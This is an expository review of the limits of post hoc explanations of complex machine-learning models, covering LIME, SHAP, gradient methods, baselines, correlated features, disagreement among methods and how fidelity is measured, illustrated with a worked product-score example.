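# Limitations of post hoc explanations of complex models

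## What a post hoc explanation is, and why it only approximates

A post hoc explanation is a simplified account of how a machine-learning model behaves, which a separate method produces after the model has been trained. Banks, hospitals and courts use such models to turn inputs (a borrower's debts, the pixels of an X-ray) into an output (a risk score, a diagnosis), and the people who act on the output or are affected by it often ask for the reasons behind it. A person can read those reasons directly from some models, such as a four-line scorecard, but not from the millions of numerical weights in a neural network. An analyst therefore uses a second method to produce a short account of the network, such as a list of influential inputs or a small formula. Because this account is simpler than the network, it can describe the network's behavior correctly for some inputs and incorrectly for others.

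A model whose workings a person cannot follow is usually called a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says a model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Size alone can make a model too complicated. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that a doctor who examined a diagnostic network would often find millions of weighted parameters, far more than short-term memory can hold. The opposite of a black box is an interpretable model, which its designers have kept simple enough for a person to read directly, for example by using only a few variables or a short list of rules.

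A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why an applicant got a particular score. A global explanation describes the model as a whole. A partial dependence plot, for example, traces how the output changes across the entire dataset as one input varies. Explanations also differ in form. A surrogate is a simple model, often a linear formula or a small decision tree, that an analyst fits to the black box's outputs rather than to real-world outcomes, so that it imitates the black box. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its part in a prediction. The two forms overlap, since the coefficients of a linear surrogate can serve as attributions. People who build these methods, as well as their critics, use the word "approximation". Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat any explanation of a prediction as a model in its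 own right, and for complex models they define it as "any interpretable approximation of the original model".

### LIME and SHAP

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which builds a local surrogate from altered inputs. To explain why a classifier marked an email as spam, LIME makes thousands of copies of the email, each with a random selection of words removed, and records the classifier's output for each copy. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then fits a linear formula to the weighted results, using no more words than the user allows. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, showing how much each of those words pushed the output towards or away from spam.

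SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, is Lundberg and Lee's own method and borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from a baseline, the average output one would expect without knowing anything about the case. It then adds the case's features one at a time and notes how far the expected output moves at each step. When features interact, the size of a feature's step depends on which features came before it, so SHAP goes through every possible order and averages each feature's steps over all of them. Those averages are the attributions. Together with the baseline they add up to exactly the output the model gave for that case, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. (In practice the number of orders is so large that software usually estimates the averages.)

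Approximate explanations can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the explanation attributed the prediction mainly to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A linear formula over a few words was enough to show that the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset.

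### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is how closely the explanation's outputs match the model's on stated inputs, which an analyst can measure by running both on the same cases. Faithfulness is whether the explanation reflects what the model actually uses to reach its output, and comparing outputs cannot establish that. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make a similar distinction and separate both from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They worry that a judge could mistake a convincing explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's reasoning.

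Rudin gives an example of an explanation with high fidelity but no faithfulness. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and never receives a person's race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the datasets Rudin discusses, a surrogate could reproduce the model's predictions fairly well with the rule that a person will be arrested because they are black. That reason would be false even though the outputs mostly agree. (Rudin was referring to a real dispute over the American risk tool COMPAS.) If an explanation's outputs differ from the model's for some inputs, however, it cannot correctly describe how the model reached its predictions for those inputs.

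The same gap appears in much larger systems. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines whether an openly available language model can stand in for one that researchers cannot inspect. It reports that neither matching predictions nor matching internal mechanisms guaranteed matching attributions.

The literature uses "fidelity" and "faithfulness" inconsistently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that some authors treat the two words as synonyms, and that competing measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations differently. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, also uses the words interchangeably, but for a different property, closeness to the true relationships in the data. Readers therefore have to check which two things a fidelity score compares.

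How closely a surrogate matches a model is separate from how well it predicts the data. In the regression experiments of *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates often tracked a neural network's outputs closely but predicted the actual outcomes worse than the network did, and in some cases worse than a plain linear model trained directly on the data. The surrogates reproduced most of the network's behaviour but missed the part that made it accurate. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a perfectly faithful account of a perfectly accurate model describes only the model, because a model can predict a phenomenon without working the way the phenomenon does.

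### Must every explanation be wrong?

Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong". If an explanation agreed with the black box on every input, it would compute the same function and could replace it. Since the explanation is readable, the original model would have been interpretable all along. Any simpler account of a true black box must therefore disagree with it on at least one input.

Jacovi and Goldberg reach the same conclusion by observing that an approximation loses information. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they had already conceded that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model.

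Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, formalizes the argument as a theorem. Rao measures a function's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. If an explanation agreed with the model on every input, the two would be the same function and so have the same complexity. An explanation less complex than the model must therefore differ from it on at least one input.

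Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related result that also covers systems with random outputs, such as language models. They show that a measure of how badly a system predicts its environment, plus the length of a completely faithful explanation of the system, cannot fall below the complexity of the environment, apart from small terms. A system that predicts a complex environment well therefore needs an explanation too long for anyone to read. Suzuki and Wang conclude that explanations should cover only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the intended use.

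These points are hard to dispute, but they establish less than the slogan suggests. Rao's theorem concerns the complexity of the function, not the size of the model. A network with ten million weights may have learned something simple, in which case a short, exact explanation exists. A formula that a company keeps secret may be simple too. Under Rudin's argument, such a model counts as interpretable, though its users may not know this until somebody finds the explanation. There is no general way to check whether one exists, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. It's prudent to assume, without proof, that a large model trained on messy data has no short, exact explanation.

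The theorem also does not specify how large the error is or where it occurs. The guaranteed disagreement might be a tiny difference on an input that never occurs, or it might be a reversed decision for a tenth of all loan applicants. Rudin considers a case like the second, arguing that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so one cannot trust the explanation, and hence cannot trust the black box. This holds if users cannot tell which tenth is wrong, but a user who knows that the disagreements all fall among, say, applicants with no credit history can rely on the explanation for everybody else. Rao's results allow for this, because a local explanation can be much simpler than a global one and still be accurate over its region.

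An explanation that predicts about as well as the model it simplifies when tested can fail later if the population shifts, even if neither the explanation nor the model has changed. Suppose their average losses on today's cases are within 0.01 of each other, but within one group of cases the explanation's loss exceeds the model's by at least 0.5 on average. If the population then shifts so that a tenth of the cases come from that group and the rest arrive as before, Li's bound puts the explanation's average loss above the model's by at least 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.01, or 0.04.

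A post hoc explanation can also avoid being wrong by answering a narrower question. SHAP's attributions, when computed exactly, add up to the model's output and correctly describe how that output divides among the features, given a particular baseline and way of averaging. Rudin partly accepts this, and proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than "explanations". But a summary can omit what the reader needs. Rudin's example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. For one photograph of a dog, the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same. Each may have correctly shown which parts of the image influenced the network, but neither indicated how the network used them.

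Defenders of post hoc explanations mostly accept that these explanations are approximations. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare them to Newtonian physics, which fails at very large and very small scales but is safe for everyday engineering because engineers know where it fails. The recipient of an explanation likewise has to know where it is reliable, where it breaks down and where its reliability is uncertain. They found that the field in 2018 generally avoided testing this. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, sets a similar condition for scientific work, where an explanation must be presented as an approximation and its users must test it. Hatherley and colleagues stress that users still benefit from such explanations, and cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations made people better at predicting how a change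 in a model's input would affect its output.

The two camps are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. They disagree about whether explanations with known limits are good enough when the stakes are high (Rudin would use an interpretable model instead). Anyone using an explanation can assume it has errors, and the task is to find out where it errs and about what.

### An example small enough to check

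A risk score that multiplies two features, f = x1 · x2, equals 2 when x1 = 2 and x2 = 1. A formula this short doesn't need a surrogate, but it is a useful example because the reader can see the surrogate's entire error.

A local linear explanation asks how the score responds to small changes around the case. With x2 held at 1, one more unit of x1 adds 1 to the score. With x1 held at 2, one more unit of x2 adds 2. The linear formula with those slopes that also gives 2 at the case is

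g = 2 + 1 · (x1 − 2) + 2 · (x2 − 1) = x1 + 2 · x2 − 2.

A weighted fit in the manner of LIME gives the same formula if the altered inputs lie evenly around the case, though a lopsided neighbourhood would tilt it. Subtracting the explanation from the model leaves x1 · x2 − x1 − 2 · x2 + 2, which factors neatly:

f − g = (x1 − 2)(x2 − 1).

| Input (x1, x2) | Model f | Explanation g | Error f − g |
|---|---|---|---|
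| (2, 1), the case | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (2.1, 1.1) | 2.31 | 2.30 | 0.01 |
| (10, 1) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| (4, 3) | 12 | 8 | 4 |

The explanation is exact at the case and very good close by. At (4, 3) it gives 8 where the model gives 12. The error doesn't depend on distance alone, however. At (10, 1), far from the case, the explanation is still exact, because the error is the product of the changes in the two features and only one has changed. At (1, 2), much nearer, it is off by half the model's score. The explanation is too low when both features rise or both fall, and too high when one rises and the other falls.

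Mittelstadt and colleagues name two weaknesses of linear explanations. They miss curvature, where a feature's effect varies with the size of the change, and dependence between features, where one feature's effect depends on the value of another. The product score has no curvature in either feature on its own, so all of the linear explanation's error comes from dependence. The example also shows that fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. Wherever x2 equals 1, the explanation's output matches the model's exactly, even though the explanation adds the features and the model multiplies them.

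SHAP handles the same interaction by averaging over the orders in which the features can be introduced. For simplicity, suppose the baseline is the single input (0, 0), where the score is 0. Introducing x1 first leaves the score at 0, because x2 is still 0, and then introducing x2 raises it to 2. In the other order, the score rises when x1 is introduced. Averaged over the two orders, each feature has an attribution of 1, and the attributions sum exactly to the score of 2.

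A different model, h = 0.5 · x1 + x2, also gives 2 at (2, 1), and its attributions from the same baseline are also 1 and 1. But at (4, 3) it gives 5, while the product gives 12. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) shows that SHAP attributions, as usually computed, recover a model that is a sum of one-feature terms, like h, but that a model with an interaction between two features needs another number for the pair. A reader who has only the score and the two attributions therefore cannot tell whether they came from the product or the sum.

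## Choosing what the explanation should approximate

For the score x1 · x2 at (2, 1), one standard method gives x1 and x2 attributions of 1 and 2, another gives 1 and 1, and a third gives 2 and 2. All three results are correctly calculated. They differ because the methods fit a simple formula to the score on different inputs and measure error differently. An analyst who picks a method by name is also choosing the inputs and the error measure, often without noticing.

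Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put the choices into one framework, which they call local function approximation. Let f be the black box and x0 the case. The analyst picks:

- a class G of simple models, usually linear formulas;
- a neighbourhood Z, which is a rule for generating altered versions of the case at random;
- a loss ℓ, which measures how far a simple model g is from f on an altered input.

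The explanation is the simple model with the lowest expected loss:

g* = the g in G that minimises E[ℓ(f, g, x0, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z.

The symbol ξ stands for the random alteration. Some methods add it to the case's values and others multiply the values by it, for example by 0 to remove a feature. Han and colleagues' one condition on the loss is that its average over the neighbourhood must be zero if and only if f and g agree on every input there.

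They show that eight popular methods fit this description, each with a linear formula as the simple model. The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the case, and SmoothGrad averages those slopes over noisy copies of the case. Integrated gradients averages the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the case, then multiplies each average by the feature's change from the baseline. Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records how far the output drops. KernelSHAP computes SHAP's attributions by weighted regression, and C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to the case. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each method to the product score, with (0, 0) as the baseline where the method needs one.

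| Method | Altered inputs | What the fit minimises | Result at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The case plus noise that shrinks to nothing | Squared gap between slopes | (1, 2) |
| SmoothGrad | The case plus Gaussian noise | Squared gap between slopes | (1, 2) |
| C-LIME | The case plus Gaussian noise | Squared gap between outputs | (1, 2) |
| Integrated gradients | The case times a random factor between 0 and 1 | Squared gap between slopes | (1, 1) |
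| Gradient × input | The case times a factor just below 1 | Squared gap between slopes | (2, 2) |
| Occlusion | The case with one feature set to 0 | Squared gap between the formula and the drop in output | (2, 2) |
| KernelSHAP | The case with random features set to 0, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Squared gap between outputs | (1, 1) |
| LIME | The case with random features set to 0, weighted by closeness to the case | Squared gap between outputs | Between (1, 1) and (2, 2) |

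The gradient (1, 2) gives the two slopes of the local linear explanation worked out earlier. An applicant who can improve one of the features slightly needs to know these slopes. Occlusion gives (2, 2) because the score falls from 2 to 0 when either feature is removed. These numbers show how much the score would lose without a feature, but they add up to 4, so they are not shares of the score. The Shapley values (1, 1) are shares, and they add up to 2. Integrated gradients gives the same shares. Between (0, 0) and (2, 1) the slopes grow evenly from (0, 0) to (1, 2), so they average (0.5, 1), and multiplying by the distances 2 and 1 gives (1, 1).

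Some explanations differ only in their units. A gradient gives the change in score per unit of a feature, while most of the other methods return an amount of score. If the model is the linear formula 3 · x1 + x2 and the case is (1, 10), the gradient is (3, 1) and ranks x1 first. Occlusion, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients all give (3, 10) and rank x2 first. The rankings conflict even though the model is linear and none of the explanations is approximate. Han and colleagues found the same difference when they explained 100 predictions of a linear regression for life expectancy. The gradient and SmoothGrad returned the regression's weights, whereas LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input returned the weights multiplied by the inputs.

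They count this against the multiplying methods. Their guiding principle is that a method should recover the black box whenever the black box is simple enough to belong to G, so they recommend gradients, SmoothGrad or C-LIME for continuous data. But they also point out that a small change to the loss lets the multiplying methods recover the weights of a linear model. The objection is also weaker than it looks because a reader who wants shares of the output may prefer the product anyway. Their other example, f = sin(πx) at x = 1, shows a more serious problem. A method that only switches the feature on and off tries just two values and cannot detect anything the model does between them. The output is 0 both at x = 1 and at the baseline x = 0, so such a method gives the feature an attribution of zero, although the slope at x = 1 is −π.

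### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Define the distance between f and the class G as the smallest worst-case loss that any simple model can achieve over the whole input domain:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of max over x of the loss between f and g at x.

If an explanation g* keeps its loss below some small number everywhere in its own neighbourhood, the theorem guarantees that the same case has another neighbourhood where the maximum loss of g* is at least d(f, G).

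To prove this, let the adversarial input be the point in the whole domain where g* is furthest from f. Define a new neighbourhood by sampling evenly along the straight line from the case to that input. The line includes the adversarial input, so the maximum loss on it is the worst loss g* has anywhere. That loss is at least d(f, G), the smallest worst-case loss that any member of the class can achieve.

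If x1 runs from 0 to 4, x2 runs from 0 to 3, and the loss is the absolute error, the distance for the product score can be calculated exactly. The score at (4, 3), minus the scores at (4, 0) and (0, 3), plus the score at (0, 0), is 12 for the product and 0 for any linear formula. The absolute errors at the four corners must therefore add up to at least 12, so at least one of them is 3 or more. The linear formula tangent to the product at the centre of the rectangle has a largest error of exactly 3, so d(f, G) = 3. The formula fitted at (2, 1) has an error of 4 at (4, 3). The line of inputs from (2, 1) to (4, 3) is one of the bad neighbourhoods that the theorem guarantees.

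That neighbourhood may be of no practical interest. The adversarial input can be anywhere in the domain, including places where no applicant or patient has ever been, and the proof calls the line a neighbourhood only because it starts at the case. If no real applicant has both features high, the error of 4 at (4, 3) harms nobody. The theorem also concerns the maximum loss, so the explanation may be accurate along most of the line and fail only near its end. When f is itself a member of G, the distance is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. What survives these limits is still useful: it makes no sense to ask for the best explanation of a prediction without naming the inputs on which it should be good. (How to find a region of real cases where an explanation holds is a separate problem.)

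Han and colleagues compared explanation methods on a neural network that predicts life expectancy. They set the features each method ranked lowest to zero and measured how much the prediction changed. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added Gaussian noise to the features instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Each group performed best on the kind of alteration it had been fitted to, so an analyst can decide the result of such a test by choosing the alteration.

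### How LIME's settings change its answer

LIME has no single result in the table because its result depends on the kernel, the rule by which a copy's weight falls as the copy gets further from the case. Suppose every feature that LIME switches off multiplies the copy's weight by q, a number between 0 and 1. For the product score there are four possible copies. The intact copy has an output of 2 and a weight of 1. The two copies with one feature missing have an output of 0 and a weight of q, and the copy with both missing has an output of 0 and a weight of q². A weighted linear fit with an intercept then gives each feature the coefficient

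2 / (1 + q).

The coefficients are close to 1, like the Shapley values, when the kernel is wide (q close to 1), and close to 2, like occlusion, when it is narrow (q close to 0). At q = 0.5 they are about 1.33. Neither the data nor the model determines which q is right, so the analyst has to choose it.

KernelSHAP fixes the weights instead of letting the user choose them. A copy that keeps k of M features gets a weight proportional to (M − 1) / (C · k · (M − k)), where C is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the fit to match both the baseline output and the model's actual output. The drawback is that copies far from the case matter as much as copies close to it, so "local" means something different here than in LIME.

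For tables of numbers, LIME also needs a rule for where to sample. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, examined a version that draws inputs from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, regardless of where the case lies, and relies on the kernel to make the fit local. The default kernel width was 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, so it did not depend on how quickly the model's behaviour changed near the case. They trained a random forest on two interlocking half-moons of points and used LIME to explain three predictions far apart from each other. The boundary between the classes ran in a different direction near each case, but LIME produced three lines with similar slopes, close to the overall trend of the data. The explanations therefore favoured features that mattered across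 the whole dataset over those that mattered only locally.

Narrowing the kernel did not consistently help. Laugel and colleagues scored how well each surrogate agreed with the model in a small sphere around the case, with 1 as a perfect score. Tuning the width raised the average score from 0.89 to 0.96 on the half-moons and from 0.67 to 0.70 on a credit dataset, but lowered it from 0.85 to 0.83 on a tennis dataset. Their own method first finds the nearest input that the model classifies differently and then samples around that input. It scored 0.97, 0.85 and 0.98 on the three datasets.

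That method improves the fit partly by changing its target to the nearest stretch of the decision boundary. This suits a rejected applicant who wants to know what separates her from an acceptance. It is less suitable for someone who wants to know why her risk score is 0.9 rather than 0.8, since both scores may be well inside the rejected region. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) also note, in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, that the boundary may pass the case on several sides, so samples around a single point on it can miss other relevant stretches.

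Poyiadzi and colleagues compared the neighbourhoods that several local methods generated for the same prediction and found them very different. They describe LIME as sampling around the case being explained, whereas Laugel and colleagues describe it as sampling around the mean of the data, although the two papers share three authors. An analyst who reports using LIME should therefore also report the sampling distribution and the kernel width.

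### The baseline

Methods that remove a feature have to replace it with something, and the choice of replacement can change even the sign of an attribution. For example, the product score at (2, 1) can be measured from the baseline (0, 2) instead of (0, 0). The score at the baseline is still 0, so the attributions must still add up to 2. If x1 changes first, from 0 to 2, the score rises to 4, and changing x2 from 2 to 1 then lowers it to 2. If x2 changes first, the score stays at 0, and changing x1 then raises it to 2. Averaging over the two orders gives x1 an attribution of 3 and x2 an attribution of −1. With the baseline (1, 1), x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0, because x2 already has its baseline value.

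All three answers are correct comparisons. This applicant's lower x2 reduced her score relative to a reference applicant whose x2 is 2. A lender who tells her only that x2 "counted against" her leaves out the comparison that makes the statement true. An average applicant, a typical accepted applicant and a row of zeros are different references, and a row of zeros may include impossible values, such as a blood pressure of 0.

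In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) studied a model that detects floods in satellite radar images. They explained its predictions by altering one patch of the image at a time and recording how the predicted probability of water changed. They varied the size and shape of the patches and used five replacements, including the lowest value in the image channel, the mean of the background class, a patch from elsewhere and the patch's own pixels in shuffled order. For the same model and image, the resulting maps of important regions were ambiguous and sometimes contradicted each other. Calm water looks dark in radar images, for example, so a patch filled with the lowest value may look like more water instead of an empty area. Schlegel and Hänsch conclude that the replacement is part of the explanation, and that anyone who interprets the map has to take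 it into account.

### When features move together

SHAP usually replaces the fixed baseline with an average over the data, which raises a further question when features are correlated. Consider a model that returns x1 and ignores x2, in a population where x2 always equals x1 and both have a mean of 0. For the case being explained, (2, 2), the model returns 2.

Conditional Shapley values average the output over the people who share the known features. If only x2 = 2 is known, x1 must also be 2, so the expected output is 2. Whichever feature comes first raises the expectation from 0 to 2, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, the attributions are (1, 1). Interventional Shapley values, which many papers call marginal, set the known features and draw the others from the population as if they were unrelated to the known ones. If only x2 is set to 2, x1 still averages 0, and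 so does the output. x1 therefore gets all the credit, and the attributions are (2, 0).

The conditional values give half the credit to a feature the model never uses. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses an almost identical example to argue that conditional values mislead when features are highly correlated. The interventional values avoid this, but computing them requires querying the model on inputs such as (2, −1), which never occur. This is harmless here because the model ignores x2 on those inputs too, but it can be harmful with a trained model, because training does not ensure sensible outputs on such inputs.

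A slightly different model computes 6 · x1 − 5 · x2. This equals x1 whenever x2 equals x1, so the two models give the same output on every input that occurs. The conditional values at (2, 2) are again (1, 1), but the interventional values are now (12, −10), because for a linear model each is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Someone who cares only about the population as it is may call those numbers an artefact, but they are needed by anyone worried that a data-entry error or a change in the population will make x1 and x2 differ. The two models would then behave very differently.

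Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither version is right in general. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 people in an American health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index no credit, while conditional values gave it some and reduced the credit of the other features. Crediting a feature the model doesn't use is a mistake if the purpose is to describe the formula, but it can help an auditor who suspects that a model has reconstructed a forbidden feature from permitted ones. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives redlining as the classic case of a permitted variable acting as a proxy. However, conditional values alone do not settle such a suspicion.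 In the small example, they give x2 the same credit whether the model ignores it or multiplies it by −5.

Chen and colleagues also tested the two versions in practice. In the first test, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, and set the features to their averages one after another in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional value is exactly the change in log odds from setting the feature to its mean. The test does show that the interventional version suits questions about changing one input to the bank's formula, but not that a borrower can change her income without changing anything related to it.

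The second test was about discovery. It used a sparse linear model to predict a simulated drug response from the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. The response depended on 40 of those genes. A sparse model tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to relevant genes that the model had dropped. In this setting, the researcher cares about the biology and uses the model's formula only as a means to understand it.

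The resulting rule, which *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also adopts, is to use interventional values to explain the model and conditional values to explore relationships in the data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that interventional values are much simpler to estimate and can show a developer whether the model depends on body mass index or on weight. Conditional values require a second model of how the features depend on each other, and errors in that model end up in the attributions. The rule is sound but incomplete, because it doesn't cover analysts who want to explain a model's behaviour on realistic inputs only. They can compute both versions and, where the two differ much, report that the features are too dependent on each other to be credited separately.

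### When methods disagree

People often run several explanation methods and compare the results. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Almost all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers. Instead, they looked at whether two explanations had the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

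Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures of agreement between explanations. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement also requires a shared feature to be in the same position, sign agreement requires it to have the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. If two top-five lists share three features and only one of those is in the same position, feature agreement is 0.6 and rank agreement is 0.2. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a set of features that the user selects. One is the rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

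Krishna and colleagues applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods to models trained on criminal-justice records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the criminal-justice data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, agreement depended on the unit scored. The rank correlation was about 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of the image, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the researchers used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize.

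The framework of Han and colleagues explains much of this pattern. In the tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients with gradient × input, but the methods in one pair agreed poorly with those in the other. As the table above shows, the gradient and SmoothGrad add noise to the input and return slopes, whereas the other two scale the input and return amounts of output. At least part of the disagreement the data scientists encountered was therefore a difference in units, which greater accuracy would not remove.

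In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations of the same prediction. Participants saw at least some disagreement in 96% of their answers. When they preferred one explanation, they often gave reasons that had little to do with the prediction, such as the method's theory or how recent its paper was, or said that the explanation matched their intuition better. Fourteen participants said they met disagreements in their own work. Half of those relied on personal rules of thumb and 36% had no way to resolve the conflict, which the paper reports together as 86%. The remaining two people suggested measuring fidelity. This is a very small group, but the other 12 probably couldn't have done much better without knowing what each method approximates.

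More recent work tries to reduce the disagreement between methods instead of choosing one. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge et al., 2026) traces the disagreement to differences in how methods divide interactions between features and how they treat features that depend on each other. It illustrates the first with a model that contains the term 3 · x1 · x2, where x2 is equally often 1 and −1. A method that isolates x1 by averaging over x2 gives x1 no effect from this term, because the two cases cancel. A method that counts interactions in full gives x1 an effect of 3 · x1 · x2. If the data are split by the value of x2, both methods give 3 · x1 where x2 is 1 and −3 · x1 where x2 is −1.

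Their algorithm looks for such splits automatically. On hourly bicycle hire data, a single split left between 21% and 42% of the original disagreement, depending on the model and the pair of methods. Three levels of splitting, which produce at most eight regions, left between 2% and 16%. One useful split was between working days and other days, since demand peaks at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

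Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that the approach works best when effects change abruptly. The product score in the running example changes smoothly, so any reasonable number of regions leaves some interaction within each one. The splits also change what the attributions mean, because the reference average covers only one region. An explanation for a working day therefore compares the hour with other working days. Two methods that agree can also both be wrong, a warning that Schlegel and Hänsch repeat in their review.

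Disagreement can also come from the choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models of different types that make the same predictions and finds that their feature attributions still differ, mainly because of the model type. The formulas x1 and 6 · x1 − 5 · x2 are an extreme case. An institution that replaces one model with an equally accurate one may therefore have to give its customers new reasons for unchanged decisions, even if it keeps the same explanation method and baseline.

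Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose that every study state the choices behind its attributions, including how it represents an absent feature, what reference it uses and how it alters the inputs. They consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. That goes a little too far, because software can estimate a well-defined quantity badly, and stating the choices makes such errors easier to find. If LIME and KernelSHAP disagree about a loan, for example, the analyst can first make sure that both explain the same output (such as a probability or log odds), group the features in the same way and replace absent features in the same way. If the analyst then gives LIME the Shapley kernel and switches off its feature selection and any penalty on large coefficients, the two methods solve the same regression, so any remaining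 difference is due to sampling error or a bug.

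## Measuring how closely the explanation follows the model

Two methods that return the same coefficients can both be far from the model, so an analyst also has to compare the explanation with the model directly. The basic measure is fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, define it as one minus the average loss between the outputs of the explanation g and the model f:

fidelity = 1 − E[ℓ(g(x), f(x))], with x drawn from the population of interest.

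If the loss is 1 when the explanation and the model disagree and 0 otherwise, fidelity is the share of inputs on which they agree. The analyst has to choose the test inputs and the loss, then report the average loss, the largest errors and a separate figure for each group of people.

### Choosing the test inputs and the loss

The test inputs must be ones that the analyst did not use to fit the explanation. A surrogate with enough rules can match the model on every input it was fitted to and still fail on the next one. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, give a standard bound for this problem, which also covers surrogates if the model's output takes the place of the real outcome. Suppose an analyst picks a surrogate from N candidates and finds that it disagrees with the model on a share e of the n inputs used to pick it. With probability at least 1 − δ, its disagreement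 rate in the whole population is no higher than

e + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

With a million candidate rule lists, 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, the second term is 9.2 percentage points. If the analyst tests the chosen surrogate on 1,000 fresh inputs, N is 1 and the term falls to 3.9 points. With 100 fresh inputs it is 12.2 points, which matters for small groups. The bound is conservative, but it assumes that the test inputs are independent draws from the population in which people will use the explanation.

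To measure how closely an explanation follows the model, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, used half of the records to train the model, 30% to fit the explanation, 10% to tune it and the last 10% to test both.

Testing a local explanation requires inputs other than the case it explains, sampled from the neighbourhood it is meant to describe. SHAP's attributions and baseline add up to the model's output for the explained case by construction, so SHAP always scores perfectly there. Balagopalan and colleagues found perfect agreement for SHAP when the explanation used all of the model's features. LIME has no such guarantee, so its agreement with the model on the explained case is informative, but it is weak evidence of agreement on nearby inputs.

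Measured fidelity also depends on the choice of loss. If the analyst turns probabilities into decisions at a threshold of 0.5, outputs of 0.49 and 0.51 count as a disagreement, while 0.51 and 0.99 count as a match. If the analyst averages signed errors, positive and negative errors can cancel completely. The linear explanation of the product score is too high by 1 at (1, 2) and too low by 1 at (3, 2), so its mean signed error over those two inputs is 0, although its mean absolute error is 1.

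Agreement is also a poor measure when one decision is rare. If a hospital model predicts death for 3% of patients, an explanation that never predicts death agrees with it 97% of the time. One remedy is to report agreement separately for patients the model flags and patients it does not. Another is to report the AUROC, which here is the probability that the explanation scores a randomly chosen flagged patient higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one. Balagopalan and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to a logistic regression that predicted deaths in intensive care. The tree's agreement with the regression differed by only 1.2 points between men and women, but its AUROC differed by 8.1 points.

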